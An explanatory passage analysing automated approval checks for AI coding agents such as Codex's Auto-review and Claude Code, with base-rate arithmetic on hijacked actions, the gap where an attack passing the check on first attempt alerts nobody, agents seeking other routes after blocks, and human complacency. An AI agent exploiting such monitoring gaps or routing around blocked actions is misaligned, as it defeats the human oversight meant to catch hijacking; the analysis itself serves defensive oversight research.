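Automatic checks pass very few decisions to people. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

This kind of filtering raises the share of attacks among the requests a person reviews. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are hijacked, and a check flags nine of them along with 0.4% of the harmless ones. A person who reviewed everything flagged would see 49 requests, 18% of them attacks, compared with 0.1% without the check. People did much better in the studies where attacks were common.

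But the tenth attack never reaches her, because the check approved it and it runs without a prompt. Codex has a further gap, because OpenAI's *Auto-review* evaluates only requests to leave the sandbox. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent normally looks for another route, and it returns to manual approval only after repeated blocks. A hijacked agent whose action passes the check on the first attempt therefore alerts nobody.

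A person who sees only blocked actions can correct the check's false alarms, but she can also approve an attack it rightly stopped. She can't catch attacks the check missed, which is what a backstop has to do. To catch those, she would have to inspect approved actions too, and in Anthropic's experiment, people who did so would have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Whether people look less once a machine has checked

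People probably relax when they know software is checking. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The manager at Garner Health says employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. The Nuro engineer runs three or four sessions at once, and he left one agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m., presumably unwatched. In HAT-Lab, some people who missed an attack came to trust agents more because they had seen warnings.

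None of this measures how carefully people read a request that software has already approved. To test this directly, researchers could show two groups the same requests and tell only one group that software had approved them. Without such a test, the size of the effect on how carefully people read is unknown.

A developer who relaxes because she has a check may still let fewer dangerous commands through than a careful developer without one. Suppose a careful developer catches 60% of dangerous commands on her own, and a check catches 89%. If their mistakes are unrelated and she stays careful, 4.4% get past both. If the check makes her so complacent that she catches only 14%, 9.5% get past both, which is about twice as many but far fewer than the 40% she would miss alone. This advantage disappears when an attacker finds a method that reliably defeats the check, because she will then be least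 attentive to the commands it gets wrong.
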